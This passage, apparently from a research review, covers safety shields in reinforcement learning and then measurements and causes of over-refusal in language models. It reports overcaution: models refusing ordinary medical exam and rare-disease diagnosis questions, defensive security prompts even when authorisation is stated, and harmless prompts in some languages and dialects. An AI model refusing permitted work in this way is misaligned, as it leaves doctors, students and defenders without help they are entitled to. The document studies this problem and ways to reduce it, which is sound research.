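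When a shield blocks an action, it also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is safe. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues point out that their shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one for which there is too little data, much as an out-of-distribution monitor confuses unfamiliar images with ones the model gets wrong.

The extra caution doesn't always make the agent safer, either. In a simulation where one aircraft had to avoid another, the agent soon found an imperfect route that seemed fairly safe because the agent had flown it often. The cautious shield then kept the agent on that route, although there may have been a safer one through states it had hardly explored.

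### Training with a shield or adding one later

Developers can use a shield from the start of training, so that the agent learns only from actions the shield allows, or add one afterwards. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated cruise-control task, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Several safe actions may be available when a shield intervenes, so they also tested different rules for choosing the replacement, with lower costs indicating better performance.

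| Shield | Average cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added later, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added later, replacement chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Added later, replacement chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Used during training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Training with the shield lowered the cost by 39% compared with adding it after training and replacing blocked actions at random. Even the best rule for choosing replacements recovered only a small part of that difference.

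Adding a shield after training reduces performance more than training with one, because the agent's plan may depend on actions that the shield forbids. For example, a delivery robot might learn a short cut across a busy road. A shield added afterwards stops it at the kerb, when it has gone most of the way and has no good plan for getting anywhere else. If the robot had trained with the shield, it would have learned to take the footbridge from the start.

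The table also shows that the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much a shield reduces performance. The rule that intervened least reduced performance the most, and the rule that intervened most reduced it the least of the three shields added later.

Across the tasks, agents without a shield had the lowest costs when the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training was small, but they broke the safety rules. Larger penalties made violations less common but did not rule them out. The researchers found no violations when they tested the shields used in these comparisons.

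Könighofer and colleagues got a different result in their Snake experiments. They trained four agents, then ran each for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to 1%. Two of the agents also received a penalty during training for each action the shield blocked.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1% | 698 | 906 |
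| Shield at 1%, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield at 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield in place, all four agents did about equally well, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. Adding a shield to the agent that had trained without one did not hurt its performance, and its wins rose from 870 to 913. This is probably because a collision usually loses the game, so the agent had already learned to avoid most of what the shield forbids. In the cruise-control task, driving closer keeps increasing the reward until just before a crash, so an agent trained without a shield has more reason to rely on dangerous positions.

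Agents trained with a shield won far fewer games once it was removed, because they had never experienced the collisions it prevented. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that such agents need the shield after training too.

### Comparing an action with the backup

A fixed limit on risk can be too strict when the system is already in danger. Suppose a car is sliding on ice and has a 40% chance of crashing even if it brakes perfectly. A shield that blocks every action with more than a 5% risk would forbid everything, including steering into an empty lane.

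Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare each action with a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the backup policy, and let $Q(s,\text{backup})$ be the risk of following the backup policy straight away. Their shield intervenes only if

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\text{backup}) > \eta$$

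where $\eta$ is a small tolerance. In the sliding car, this rule blocks actions that make a crash noticeably more likely than braking does, and allows the rest.

Wagener and colleagues proved a limit on how much performance this method can lose. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the trained agent's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

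Here $P$ is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss from imperfect training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total reward is 100. If the best policy would trigger an intervention 1% of the time, the shield can lower the total by at most 2 points. At 50%, the limit is 100 points, the same as the highest possible total, so it doesn't constrain the loss.

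This limit applies to the average loss over all starting situations. If the best policy needs a forbidden manoeuvre in only one rare situation, $P$ is small, so the average loss is small even if the agent fails completely in that situation.

Raising the tolerance $\eta$ permits more actions, but the small extra risks can accumulate to as much as $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points could raise the overall risk by as much as 10 percentage points.

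On two simulated robots, agents trained with this method had far fewer unsafe runs during training than agents trained with standard safe-learning methods. On the more complex robot, they performed about as well after training as agents trained with one of the standard methods. When the shield used a cruder rule for when to intervene, the robot was never unsafe during training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the shield.

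### Shields that adapt

If a car could measure its grip, its shield would not have to assume ice. When the measurement showed that the brakes could deliver at least 6 m/s², the shield would need to allow only 33 m for stopping from 20 m/s, instead of 100 m.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built adaptive shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. One of them controls a simulated train that has to stop before a fixed point on a track whose slope it does not know. A fixed shield has to assume the steepest possible downhill slope everywhere, which lengthens the estimated stopping distance. The adaptive shield works out the slope from the train's measured acceleration. Because the designers have specified how quickly the slope can change, the shield can also use each measurement to work out how steep the track could be a little further on.

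| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in any of these tasks. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the reward lost with the fixed one on the hill, almost four fifths on the irregular tracks, and nearly all for the aircraft. In a fourth task, a robot had to find a bridge across a river in the dark. It never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it did about as well as without a shield.

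In return, the guarantee becomes weaker. Sensor readings are noisy, so a calculated limit on the slope may be wrong. Feng and colleagues give the shield a safety budget, a total probability of error that it may use up as it refines its estimates. In most of their tasks the budget is one in ten million per episode, so over a million episodes the guarantee would allow up to a 10% chance of at least one failure. The guarantee also depends on the designers being right about the sensor noise and how quickly the slope can change. A car's grip can change within a metre at the edge of a frozen puddle, so a shield that assumed gradual changes would be most dangerous in unusual conditions.

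*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers hidden properties of its surroundings and uses conformal prediction to filter out actions that might be unsafe. In simulations, it reduced safety violations compared with other methods, and the agents performed competitively. The theoretical guarantee bounds only the average rate of safety costs, and only under certain assumptions.

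On 5% of training steps, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues had their agent pick at random from all actions, including those the shield would have blocked. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five tasks, including the gravity well. Some of the data that make this shield less conservative therefore come from steps on which it gives no protection.

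### Fighter jets flying low

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use a shield of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It combines the aircraft's position with digital terrain maps and pulls the aircraft up if it comes dangerously close to the ground. The system has saved lives, including that of a trainee pilot who lost consciousness under high acceleration (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

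Fighter pilots also fly close to the ground on purpose, and a needless automatic climb could then spoil the manoeuvre or expose the aircraft to an enemy. Testers call these climbs "nuisance fly-ups". According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, the last test flight examined whether the F-16 could fly at low level without nuisance fly-ups, over terrain that included Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. It also included many re-creations of typical F-16 accidents, to check that the system still intervened when it should.

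The tests included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These totals can't be used to calculate a nuisance rate because the testers deliberately triggered many of the recoveries. A useful rate would count nuisance fly-ups per hour of intentional low flying. Dividing by all flight hours would make the system look better the more time its pilots spent at high altitude.

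### Average rewards and rare safe states

The F-16 testers sought out an unusual but legitimate situation and checked whether the shield interfered. None of the simulated experiments described here separately measures how much a shield reduces performance in rare but safe states, because their results are averages over whole episodes or games. Feng and colleagues report results for regular and irregular tracks separately, but each figure is still an average over many tracks.

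Such averages could easily miss a serious loss. On the irregular tracks, the adaptive shield's average reward was 9.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across repetitions of the experiment. If the shield had made the train earn nothing on one track in fifty, the average would have fallen by only about 0.2.

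## Which harmless requests do language models refuse?

Engineers can switch off a shield and run the same controller without it, but refusal training changes the language model itself, and companies rarely release the version from before that training. Researchers therefore usually measure over-refusal by sending a model prompts they consider harmless and counting the refusals. This gives a false-positive rate but doesn't show how much the training reduced performance.

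### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the first well-known test, contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The questions are divided equally among ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games and private details about fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful counterparts by changing as few words as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. These show when a model does well on the harmless questions only because it answers everything.

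The researchers judged the responses by hand, with two people reading each one. They counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer was wrong. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with Meta's original standing instructions and 14% without them. GPT-4 fully refused 16 questions (6.4%), and 13 of those were among the 25 about fictional characters' private details.

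*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse harmless prompts, using prompts written by a language model. That model, which had few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. One asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was harmless. If they judged a prompt harmful, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt stayed in the test if the three models considered the answer safe. The test contains 80,000 prompts, and the researchers estimate that less than 2% of them are harmful.

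OR-Bench also has a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, which the researchers selected because several leading models had refused them. A model's refusal rate on this set is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model refuses ordinary users.

### Do cautious models refuse more of everything?

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

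A large audit from May 2026 seems to contradict this. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download, using XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets of prompts about demographic groups. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts answered unsafely | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
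|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the first two columns was −0.03, so a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts was almost no use for predicting how often it gave unsafe answers.

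Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers to them. A model that responds safely without refusing, for instance by correcting a prejudiced assumption in the question, would therefore look lax by the first measure and safe by the second.

The audit's correlation also depends heavily on Airavata, which refused far more harmless prompts than any other model and still gave many unsafe answers. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers, though with only 20 models left, that could be chance. Qwen-2.5-7B's result is more informative than either correlation because it shows that even a small model can have low rates of both errors on this test.

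The refusal rates are fairly reliable, since a second judging model produced almost the same rates. The two models' labels for which answers were unsafe matched much less closely.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that give orders to a care robot. On average, they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and a model's rate of refusing these had almost no correlation with how often it broke safety rules (−0.10).

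### How the choice of test changes the result

In the audit, Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but less than 2% on XSTest. Teuken refused more than twice as many on XSTest as on OR-Bench. Which of the two models refuses fewer harmless prompts therefore depends on the test.

The measured effect of safety training varies in the same way. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after ordinary safety fine-tuning, further training on examples of how to respond to harmful and harmless requests. They also tested their own method, UpSafe°C, which adds components that specialise in handling harmful requests. They used OR-Bench's hard set and 1,000 English prompts from another test, MORBench.

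| Test set | Safety training added | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard set | None | 26.23% | 2.20% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.88% | 0.98% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | UpSafe°C | 30.11% | 9.70% |
| MORBench | None | 2.90% | 0.60% |
| MORBench | Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.20% | 0.20% |
| MORBench | UpSafe°C | 5.90% | 3.60% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised full refusals by about 14 percentage points on the hard set and 9 points on MORBench. The MORBench increase was proportionally much larger, roughly quadrupling the rate. Researchers using only the hard set might have concluded that the model was already so strict that the extra training made a moderate difference.

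### Partial refusals

A partial refusal combines a refusal with an answer. When Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2 about good ways to kill time at an airport, it declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal and then listed some ways to pass the time. The user got the answer along with an odd lecture, but other partial refusals may leave out exactly what the user needed.

Partial refusals need their own category because the way researchers count them can change a result. If only full refusals count, UpSafe°C's refusal rate on the hard set is about 10 percentage points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. If partial refusals count too, the difference shrinks to about 1 point (39.8% against 40.9%).

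The typical partial refusal on that set was 2,227 characters long, compared with 2,787 for a full answer and 48 for a full refusal. But as Sun and colleagues point out, length doesn't show that a response is useful. Someone would have to check whether it answers the question.

Along with its lower rate of full refusals, UpSafe°C had a higher average safety score than ordinary fine-tuning on all six models that Sun and colleagues tested.

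Another comparison suggests that better protection need not mean more refusals. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that training models to break off harmful answers midway often made them refuse 10% or more of harmless queries, though it made little difference for Gemma-2-9B. Their method, which checks the model's internal activity as it writes, kept refusals of harmless queries near zero and stopped more harmful answers.

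### What the standard tests leave out

Every XSTest prompt is a single English sentence, and a language model wrote the OR-Bench prompts. Many of these prompts are everyday questions with an alarming word. A real request may include pages of code, a patient's symptoms or a paragraph in Swahili. A model could learn to answer such everyday questions and still refuse a doctor asking about a patient.

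The tests also tend to report one refusal rate for all demographic groups, but Al Hasan and Biswas reported some groups separately. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts about demographic groups in the ToxiGen dataset, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

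### Medicine

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave several models the same medical questions in July 2026 (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model from the company that made Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 serve as a common baseline.

| Questions | Fable 5 refused | Opus 4.8 refused | GPT-5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
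| PubMedQA, on the findings of research papers | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA, in the style of specialist exams | 12.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| RareBench, on diagnosing rare diseases | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the refused exam questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 MedQA questions, and all three other models in the study answered 215 of those correctly. When Fable 5 answered, it was right 96.6% of the time, at least as often as the others.

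The refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as physiology and pharmacology. Based on the published shares, Fable 5 refused about 30% of questions from the first stage of the licensing exam, which covers these subjects, and about 3% of the rest. A medical student would therefore have been refused far more often than a doctor preparing for the later stages.

The RareBench prompts list a patient's symptoms and ask for the ten most likely diagnoses. Okonkwo and colleagues tried the 1,115 refused cases again with a plainer prompt that didn't mention a specialist or rare diseases, and Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them. In one source of cases, mostly severe metabolic disorders that begin in childhood, it refused 99.7%. In another, where most of the cases it answered were autoimmune diseases in adults, it refused 48.8%. (The paper assigns these two rates to the original prompt, but the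 rates for all the sources add up to the total for the plainer one.)

The researchers ran each question only once and could not establish the cause of the refusals. Many refusals contained no text, which suggests that a separate safety classifier blocked the request before the model wrote anything. The person asking gets no diagnosis in either case, but if a classifier is responsible, Anthropic can adjust it without retraining the model.

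By contrast, models rarely refused mental health requests in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which tested 20 models on 610 conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication or requests from clinicians about their patients' care. Fable 5 refused three, all about Alzheimer's disease or related subjects. The other 18 models refused none.

### Defensive security

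People who defend computer systems have to study attacks, so their questions often sound like an attacker's. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from the defending side of a competition in which students protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The researchers tested three models from 2024 and counted a response as a refusal if the model declined outright, deflected the question or gave only vague advice.

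The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but it varied greatly by task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The rates imply that only about 5% of prompts contained such terms, so even if the models had refused none of those prompts, the overall refusal rate would have been about 10.6%.

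Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% for the rest. Students may have included these statements mainly when their request sounded dangerous, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the refused prompts, the refusal rate for this group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they reworded only refused prompts, the rate could hardly have risen, and some of the drop may come from resubmitting the prompts.

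Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These models are now old, so their rates don't predict what a defender would experience today. The differences between tasks are more likely to have lasted, because defenders still have to use the same vocabulary as attackers.

### Languages and dialects

In languages with little text online, models often refuse fewer harmful prompts but can still refuse harmless ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small, older models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages with the least online text, such as Swahili and Khmer. In those six, they also refused 9.8% of harmless prompts.

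*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) compares how often models refuse harmless prompts in different languages. These are some of the refusal rates for two of the models before and after the researchers gave them safety training in many languages.

| Language | Apertus, before | Apertus, after | Llama, before | Llama, after | Olmo, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 5.6% | 0.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
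| Czech | 7.0% | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 47.9% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 0% | 5.9% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Amharic | 14.3% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Basque | 22.1% | 0% | 22.0% | 4.9% | 13.5% |

Before the training, Apertus refused harmless prompts about four times as often in Basque as in Danish. The training greatly reduced refusals even in Basque, which the researchers had deliberately left out of it.

Olmo refused nearly half of the Czech prompts but few of the Amharic ones, so refusals do not always increase in smaller languages. Its Amharic may be too weak for the alarming words to trigger refusals, in which case the low rate would not mean better service.

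*TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and African languages. But in African languages they more often gave incoherent or off-topic answers, which a count of refusals would miss.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests more often in English than in another language. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English requests to complete a sentence about a group of people, and none of the equivalent Swahili requests.

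There is less evidence on dialects, and it is also mixed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts with text in African American English and 39% of those in standard English, while two other models refused almost none of either. After the researchers trained Llama to treat the dialects alike, the rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9%, but the rate for African American English was now almost twice the rate for standard English.

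*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B refused more often when users said they were Black. This difference almost disappeared when the prompt was in African American English instead. Refusals of political prompts also fell from 8.2% to almost zero when the instruction was in dialect. The researchers suspect that dialect makes the model worse at recognising sensitive subjects in general, so the lower refusal rate may come with weaker protection.

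### How newer models compare

Some needless refusals have nearly disappeared. *HealMed* (2026) asked models 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused 0.44% overall. It refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, and the Swahili and Zulu questions accounted for 14 refusals, almost all of its total. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

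Other refusals have become more common. In the care-robot study, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both high compared with other Claude models. But Okonkwo and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 refused at most 0.2% of questions on each of their written medical tests.

Fable 5's refusal rate varies even more. Anthropic reports that the model very rarely refuses harmless prompts about the company's usage rules, users' wellbeing and bias. But it refused nearly every case on RareBench, where the lists of symptoms are less like what the standard tests cover. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the successor, Fable 5.1, because that model is better at cybersecurity. The company says the updated safeguards still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more often than Opus 5's.

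## Why does refusal training spread to harmless requests?

Refusal training works by example. Developers collect harmful prompts, pair each one with a refusal, and train the model to make those refusals more likely. They usually add ordinary prompts with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{ordinary}} -\log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

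$x$ is a prompt, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $\alpha$ sets how much the refusals count. The formula doesn't specify what makes a prompt harmful, so the model has to learn that from the examples. It can lower the loss by using any feature that is common in the harmful prompts and rare in the ordinary ones.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Both kinds of refusal became more common as training went on.

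### Harmless wording as a cue

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute the spread of refusals to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. One example asks for help creating a testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also pairs refusal with the request for help, the video and the product endorsement. The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

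To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt, changing only what made it harmful. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open it and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o did not answer the rewritten prompt, they tried again. GPT-4o also wrote versions of each trigger that were progressively less like the original. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet prompt was just a request for how to obtain documents safely from an office.

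The researchers then gave refusal training to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, it refused 71% of the triggers, up from 4%, and 45% of the loosest rewordings, up from 2%. The lower rate for the rewordings fits the explanation, though 45% is still high for such harmless questions.

Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They gave a Llama 2 model harmless requests from Koala, a collection of chatbot conversations. The hidden states of the requests it refused were closer to those of their nearest triggers than the hidden states of the requests it accepted were.

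This comparison is weaker evidence than the refusal rates. The researchers measured similarity in the later layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, so the other refused requests may have resembled the triggers only because the model was about to refuse both. The model had also trained only on refusals.

The proposed remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use these pairs as the ordinary examples. Xue and colleagues tested this on the uncensored Llama 3, comparing 248 such pairs with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

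| Test | Before refusal training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers did much better than Alpaca on harmless prompts, with some loss of protection. But Alpaca is a poor baseline, because the model refused nearly all school maths with it. According to the paper's text, the triggers brought refusals below their original level, but its published rates for this model are above that level on every harmless test.

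Another experiment supports the idea that the ordinary examples need to resemble the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the triggers with looser rewordings, Koala refusals rose from 21% to 55%, while the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse fell from 8% to 3.5%.

### The stock apology

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested more directly whether models learn cues by changing the responses in the training data. They started with 256 harmful prompts whose responses explained the danger but had no refusal sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". They then added a refusal sentence only where the prompt contained a chosen word, and tested the model on 50 harmless prompts for each of five words.

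Adding the sentence to prompts containing "shoot" lowered the model's compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72% but didn't change its compliance with harmless "drug" and "steal" prompts, so the model had learned to associate the refusal with the word. However, compliance with harmless "money" prompts also fell, from 60% to 42%, and it fell at least that much whichever word the researchers chose, so some of the spread did not depend on the word.

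Training with a refusal sentence made Llama-3.1-8B answer far fewer harmless questions. It answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless questions when the training response to every harmful prompt was a refusal sentence followed by an explanation, and 71% when the response was the explanation alone. Dropping the refusal sentence left compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanations named the requested action, the model answered 80% of the harmless questions and complied with 4% of harmful prompts on the first test and 5% on the second.

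The effect can occur without a refusal. Starting each explanation of the danger with "Thank you for asking!" lowered the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%. A likely reason is that the model can choose a fixed opening based on a superficial cue, while an explanation has to fit the particular request.

### Gradient coupling

A model may still refuse harmless prompts that sound harmful, even after developers add similar prompts with correct, helpful answers to its training data. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. An example's gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss on that example, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, an adjustment made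 for one prompt also changes its responses to others.

Lu and colleagues had already found that this spillover is strong between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound like them. In one example, a model's probability of refusing a question about eliminating jobs at a company rose and fell with its probability of refusing one about "terminating people I don't like".

Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful examples point in a few shared directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared size, compared with 29% for ordinary prompts with helpful answers. Pairing the ordinary prompts with the refusals used for the harmful ones raised the figure to 57%. Repetitive refusals explain part of the concentration, which fits Kim and Kim's results, but harmful prompts add to it.

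To work out how these shared directions affect a harmless prompt $x$, the researchers define its refusal preference margin as

$$m = \log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

The margin is positive when the refusal is more likely than the answer. If it is twice as likely, the margin is about 0.69.

Let $h$ be the average gradient of the harmful examples. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the gradient for teaching the model to refuse $x$, and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient for teaching it to answer. After a small step of size $\eta$ against $h$, the margin changes by approximately

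$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} \cdot h - g_{\text{help}} \cdot h)$$

Each dot product measures how far two gradients point the same way. If the dot product is 0.6 for refusing $x$ and 0.2 for answering it, the margin rises by $0.4\eta$. Learning to refuse $h$ pushes the model towards refusing $x$ whenever the gradient for refusing $h$ overlaps more with the gradient for refusing $x$ than with the gradient for answering it. The correct label on $x$ doesn't prevent this, because that step doesn't use $x$.

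Chen and colleagues split the expression in brackets into a part $A$, which lies within the shared directions, and a remainder $R$. If $A > |R|$, a small enough step always raises the margin. They checked this condition on 200 harmless prompts that the models had not trained on, at five points during training. It held for 70% to 84% of the prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. The predicted changes in the margin correlated only weakly with the actual changes, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37.

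Even if the harmful examples raise the margin, it can still fall overall because the correctly labelled examples push it down. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary training with 100 such examples lowered the average margin from 0.215 to −0.093. The harmful examples may have slowed this improvement.

The researchers also tried giving the harmful examples half their usual weight, which should roughly halve their effect on refusal. Refusals on OKTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, fell from 7.7% to 3.3%. But refusals on OR-Bench's hard set fell only from 34.0% to 31.4%, and refusals on XSTest stayed at 10.2%. Unsafe responses on JailbreakBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 4% to 14%. If gradient coupling caused most of the remaining refusals, the results on OR-Bench and XSTest should have improved more. Chen and colleagues say they have not shown that it is the only cause.

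### Training remedies

Lu and colleagues try to reduce the spillover before refusal training begins. Their method, contrastive refinement, first trains the model on pairs of prompts. This moves the hidden states of harmful prompts away from those of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and moves the hidden states of prompts of the same kind closer together. The extra stage took less than a minute for each model. They compared the method with adding the same harmless prompts to ordinary refusal training.

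| Model | Training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training | 66% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training with added harmless prompts | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive refinement, then refusal training | 29% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 41% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training with added harmless prompts | 41% | 9% |
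| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive refinement, then refusal training | 15% | 9% |

Contrastive refinement more than halved refusals on OR-Bench, with a small loss of safety. It also reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%. Refusals on XSTest fell sharply too, but training had used those same 250 questions, so that result is weak evidence of how the method handles new prompts.

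Chen and colleagues combine a similar contrastive method with gradient projection, and call the result GOAL. For each harmless example that looks alarming, projection removes the part of its gradient that lies in the directions shared by harmful examples. The results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developer had already given it refusal training.

| Version | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | OKTest prompts refused | Unsafe responses, JailbreakBench | Unsafe responses, four other tests |
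|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.5% | 24.0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Further training with correct labels | 34.0% | 7.7% | 4% | 2.1% |
| GOAL | 23.0% | 3.0% | 4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from training on correct examples, and GOAL added a smaller gain. Fifty of those examples came from OR-Bench's hard set and none came from OKTest, so OKTest is the better test of performance on new prompts.

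GOAL's success doesn't directly confirm the explanation that inspired it, because projection doesn't change the harmful examples' gradients, which still push the model towards refusal. Chen and colleagues give another reason it could work, which is that within the shared directions, a step towards answering a prompt can raise the likelihood of refusing it more than the likelihood of answering it. They also found that removing random directions, or directions typical of ordinary prompts, increased refusals. This suggests that the directions shared by harmful examples matter, though the reason is uncertain.

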